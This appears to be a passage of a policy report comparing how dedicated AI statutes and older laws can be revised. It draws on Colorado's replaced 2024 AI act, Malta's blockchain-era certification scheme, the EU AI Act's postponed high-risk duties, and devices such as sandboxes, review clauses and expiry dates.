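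AI cases will often be harder to find than data breaches. Leaked records tend to turn up on the internet, and organisations must normally report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours. If a bank's software scores one ethnic group too low, nobody outside the bank sees it, and the bank itself may not have noticed. A small regulator that relies on complaints will mostly catch the most visible faults.

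A duty to report incidents can partly make up for a shortage of inspectors, because it moves the cost of finding faults to the companies that run the systems. Under the EU Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and Ireland's AI Office must register those that happen in Ireland. Officials can then look for patterns, such as the same fault at three hospitals. A territory without an AI act could ask its health and financial regulators to add the same duty to their licence conditions. Some firms would fail to report, so the regulator would still need to check a few firms each year and punish those that had not reported incidents.

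## How quickly each kind of law can be revised

Any rule on AI, whether in a new statute or an old one, will probably need changing. How adaptable it is depends on its revision time and its durability, both of which a government can measure. Revision time is the period between the first public proposal for a change and the day people have to obey it. Durability is how often a rule still works without amendment when the technology changes.

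Officials can estimate how long a rule will last by listing uses of AI that emerged after the legislature wrote it and counting how many it covers without amendment. English law on "pseudo-photographs", from 1994, covers the output of image generators. New Zealand's 2015 definition of an intimate recording probably does not cover deepfakes. Both rules deal with abusive images, but the English one depends on what an image looks like and New Zealand's on how someone made it. Rules about results tend to last longer because methods change faster than results do.

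A broad old rule can last a long time and still leave people unsure what it requires. Negligence law has applied to steam engines, X-ray machines and software without amendment, but it does not specify how often a clinic must check its triage tool. A government could test how clear a rule is by asking five local lawyers the same practical question. If they give five different answers, the rule has lasted partly because its requirements are unclear.

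### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado replaced its first AI law before the law applied. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite expressing "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment that arise when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care.

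Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from this kind of discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. An employer that used software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to check every year whether the software marked down older people and record the findings, even if nobody had complained. Companies that met the act's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, which made the broad duty more predictable than ordinary negligence law.

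Colorado's AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August legislators agreed only to delay it to 30 June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit by the company xAI continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, almost exactly two years after the original.

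### What the replacement dropped and kept

The new act starts on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Legislators dropped three of the main duties:

- the duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination;
- the yearly impact assessments;
- the risk-management programmes.

Colorado's replacement AI law kept most of the rules on openness. Deployers must still give people, such as a refused borrower, notice, corrections and human review, and must explain the system's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. Developers must give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

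An employer in Denver must therefore tell rejected applicants about the software, but the act no longer requires it to check for discrimination beforehand. Applicants can still sue under the older anti-discrimination laws, and the new act sets out how courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer in those cases. In effect, Colorado again relies on its existing laws to prevent discrimination and keeps a dedicated statute for notices, explanations and reviews.

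The law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the new scope of Colorado's act as narrower, because it covers only automated technology used in important decisions about people. But the scope is wider in one respect, because a fixed formula can count as well as a machine-learning model. The definition covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce scores, rankings or recommendations. This should make the act more durable, since changing how the software works will not take a company outside it.

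The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what companies must disclose after an unfavourable decision. The duty to disclose starts the same day, so a company could have almost no time to read the rules before it has to follow them.

### Why Colorado changed course

Business groups objected mainly to cost. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people who feared significant costs, as well as concern in the technology industry that companies would avoid the state. The cost argument is weaker for the smallest firms than for a company with 60 employees and no lawyer, because the 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programmes and impact assessments, as long as they did not train the system on their own data.

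Federal pressure increased shortly before the repeal, but it probably did more to hurry the change than to cause it. President Trump's order against state AI laws came in December 2025, and legislators introduced the replacement four days after the court blocked enforcement. But Polis had doubts in 2024, and legislators tried to amend the act in 2025, before the order and the lawsuit. Even without federal pressure, legislators would have faced a deadline, because their session ended in May and the act was due to take effect in June.

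Cost is the best-supported explanation for Colorado's removal of the "reasonable care" duty. Companies raised it throughout the two years, though nobody could measure it accurately because the duties had not begun. Faulty drafting may have contributed, since "reasonable care" is a vague standard for a technology with few settled practices and no other state had tested similar wording. But legislators who objected only to the wording could have clarified the duty instead of removing it.

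The Colorado case is evidence of how long an AI law takes to revise, but not of how long one stays suitable. Since the 2024 act never applied, nobody knows whether yearly assessments would have uncovered discrimination, or whether companies would really have left the state. Advances in AI did not make the act obsolete either, since employers still use software to rank applicants and the old duty would have made as much sense in 2026 as in 2024.

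The bill took 13 days to become law, but the negotiations behind it took about two years. Coloradans who expected new rights in February 2026 will get a reduced set in January 2027 at the earliest.

### Malta's law for blockchain

Malta's experience is more useful for judging durability. In July 2018, while the government was promoting the country as a centre for blockchain, its president signed the Parliament of Malta's *Innovative Technology Services and Arrangements Act* (2018). A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program that runs on one and carries out an agreement automatically. The act let developers of such software apply for a voluntary certificate from the new Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). A registered auditor would check the product first.

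In September 2018, two months after the act was signed, the authority used its consultation on the *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* to propose changes to the act, along with a certification fee of €40,000.

Demand for certificates seems to have been low, but no exact figure is public, and the authority's annual reports for 2022 and 2025 give no count. MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) records €20,000 of revenue from the authority's own operations, down from €108,500 in 2021, compared with €2.4 million of general government funding. At the fee first proposed, €20,000 would pay for half a certificate, though the authority may have charged less, and its accounts do not separate certificates from other services. It had approved at least five auditors, which suggests that it prepared for more work than it received. Malta's separate licensing law for cryptocurrency businesses also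 disappointed its supporters, with 70 per cent of firms giving up on a licence, according to MaltaToday's *Malta’s cryptocurrency flop*.

Adding AI did not require a new statute, because the 2018 act lets the minister add technologies to its list by notice (Chambers and Partners, *The Malta Digital Innovation Authority*). The authority extended certification to AI from 2019, hoping to run the first national programme of its kind. The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025) describes the programme as a set of guidance notes for applicants and auditors, and lists it as complete and inactive.

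The scheme was a poor match for AI in at least one way. The 2018 proposals included a penalty of up to €10,000 for making material changes to a certified product without the authority's approval. This requirement is a light burden for smart contracts, which are usually hard to change once they are running. But a company that updates its AI model every month would need approval repeatedly or would lose the benefit of its certificate.

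In 2022 the authority began consulting on a replacement that did not depend on a particular technology. It complained in its annual report that year that the legal process often takes longer than the technology takes to change. The new Technology Assessment Recognition Framework has replaced the original certificates and offers different levels of assurance for many kinds of software. The change from a blockchain scheme to a general one took at least four years, even though certification was voluntary and few companies stood to lose from the change.

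The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) has lasted better than its original scheme. Its *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026) describes a major revision of its legislation between 2023 and 2025, and it now leads Malta's enforcement of the EU's AI Act. When the Act arrived, the authority already had managers, technical staff and working relationships in Brussels. Taxpayers had funded it since 2018, although some of that money went to grants, scholarships and advice. A small government that wants to legislate for the latest technology could give the new body a general remit and put the technology in a list that ministers can change.

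### The EU's postponement

The EU changed its AI Act much faster than it had written it. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendment's proposal to 19 November 2025 and its entry into force to 27 July 2026, about eight months later. The original act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Even so, the amendment took effect only six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

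The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by the leasing industry body Leaseurope. The delay is sixteen months for the first group and a year for the second. The act's transparency duties still started on 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

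Moving a date is easier than agreeing on new content, but the amendment that moved the date also banned AI systems that make sexual images without consent. The ban applied just over a year after the European Commission proposed the amendment. New Zealand's deepfake bill, which would change only one definition, had still not passed by late July.

Malta published its national regulations forty days before the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Because the Act applies directly in every member state, the new dates took effect there without a Maltese vote. The Maltese authority now has powers to enforce requirements that do not yet apply. Someone in Malta who suspects that recruitment software treated them unfairly can complain to the authority, but the software's provider does not have to meet the requirements until December 2027. Malta has little room to impose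 them sooner, because the Act generally bars member states from adding their own restrictions, apart from some protections for workers.

Ireland's act came into force four days after the EU amendment, so Irish legislators had to revise a statute they had only just passed. The delay to the high-risk rules benefited governments that had done less, because a member state without an authority or a penalty regime in July 2026 gained sixteen months to prepare and had no new law to correct.

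The extra time still lets Malta's small civil service spread the hiring and training of its few specialists over a longer period, and lets companies wait for technical standards before spending money on compliance. A Maltese firm that prepared for August 2026 paid for the work early but can use most of it later if the requirements stay the same.

Jurisdictions outside the EU do not receive such changes automatically. A territory that copied the high-risk rules into its own statute, including the 2026 start date, would have had to pass an amendment in the same eight months or leave its companies with stricter duties than their EU competitors. A statute that refers to the EU rules "as amended" avoids this problem, but gives EU legislators control over part of local law.

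### How long it takes to amend older laws

Older laws have often taken longer to change than dedicated ones:

| Change | Kind of law | First public step | Binding from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's new act | Dedicated | Bill, May 2026 | January 2027 | 8 months |
| EU postponement of high-risk duties | Dedicated | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| New Zealand's biometrics code | Older privacy law | Draft, April 2024 | November 2025 | 19 months |
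| EU product liability rules | Older liability law | Proposal, September 2022 | December 2026 | 4 years 2 months |

The comparison makes dedicated laws look quicker to revise than they are. Colorado replaced duties that no company was yet performing, and the EU mainly moved dates. The product liability reform required 27 states to change their own statutes, and the biometrics code created new duties. The table is better evidence that legislators can quickly delay or reduce a duty than that they can quickly introduce one.

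Amending many statutes separately can be slow because each has its own ministry, affected industry and place in the drafting queue. If a territory needed to amend eight acts and its lawyers could prepare three AI bills a year, the last would reach the legislature in the third year. A single bill that changes all eight avoids this wait. Kazakhstan took this approach when it amended eleven statutes on the day it enacted its AI law. With a single bill, however, a dispute over one clause, on policing for example, can delay all the other changes.

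Reviewing the statutes also takes time before anyone drafts a bill. Taiwan gave its ministries two years for this review, and Switzerland will consult on a draft about two years after choosing sector-by-sector amendments. The Isle of Man's data-asset amendment moved faster, but it changed only one statute.

If eight statutes each define AI, changing the definition later means amending all eight, whereas a dedicated law has one definition to amend. Kazakhstan's parliament amended the definition of an AI system in its AI law only seven months after the president signed it. Technology-neutral statutes need no such revision as long as their wording still fits.

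### Ways to make a law easier to revise

Delegated regulations suit lists, dates, forms and technical thresholds. Malta changed its certification fees by regulation in 2023, and the EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Connecticut wrote its threshold for frontier models into the statute, so raising it would normally take another act.

The risk of letting ministers revise rules is that they could narrow a protection that legislators fought over, as Kazakhstan's ministry could do through its classification criteria. A legislature can limit this risk by requiring its own approval for any change that removes a protection, while letting ministers add protections immediately.

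Codes let a regulator write the rules, and they work well with older laws, as New Zealand's biometrics code shows. That code took nineteen months, which is not especially fast, but the Privacy Commissioner spent much of that time consulting the people it would affect. A voluntary code can be issued sooner, though companies can ignore it. A regulator can write binding rules only on subjects its statute covers.

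Regulatory sandboxes let companies develop or test products under a regulator's supervision. In Malta's sandbox, introduced in 2022, an independent technical expert assesses each project at agreed stages and meets the developer and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) together. The MDIA reports that ten applications were active in 2025 and that three participants left after completing everything they had agreed to do.

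A sandbox can help officials find out which rules need changing, though it does not change any itself. Three completed projects a year are too few to reveal a pattern, and careful companies are more likely to volunteer than careless ones. A small office may still learn more about how AI products work from these projects than from written complaints. In 2022 the Maltese authority also agreed to work with Open Loop, a programme that tries out draft rules with companies before legislators adopt them. Meta started and supports the programme, so officials would need to check whether its trials favour rules that suit Meta.

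Review clauses require a government to reconsider a law at a set time. They need few resources and suit both amended laws and a dedicated AI law, but a minister can hold a review and change nothing. A review is more useful if the statute specifies what information must be published, such as the number of complaints that regulators rejected because no law covered them. A government that relies on existing law needs this information even more, because no single authority is watching for gaps.

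An expiry date ends a rule unless the legislature renews it. In Colorado, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030 without another vote.

An expiry date on a whole AI act is riskier in a small legislature. A busy parliament could let the protections lapse by mistake, or a few members could refuse to renew them unless they won something unrelated. Companies might also delay compliance in the hope that the act would expire. It is safer to put expiry dates on exemptions, grace periods and emergency powers, and to keep the right to an explanation or a human review in place until legislators vote to remove it.
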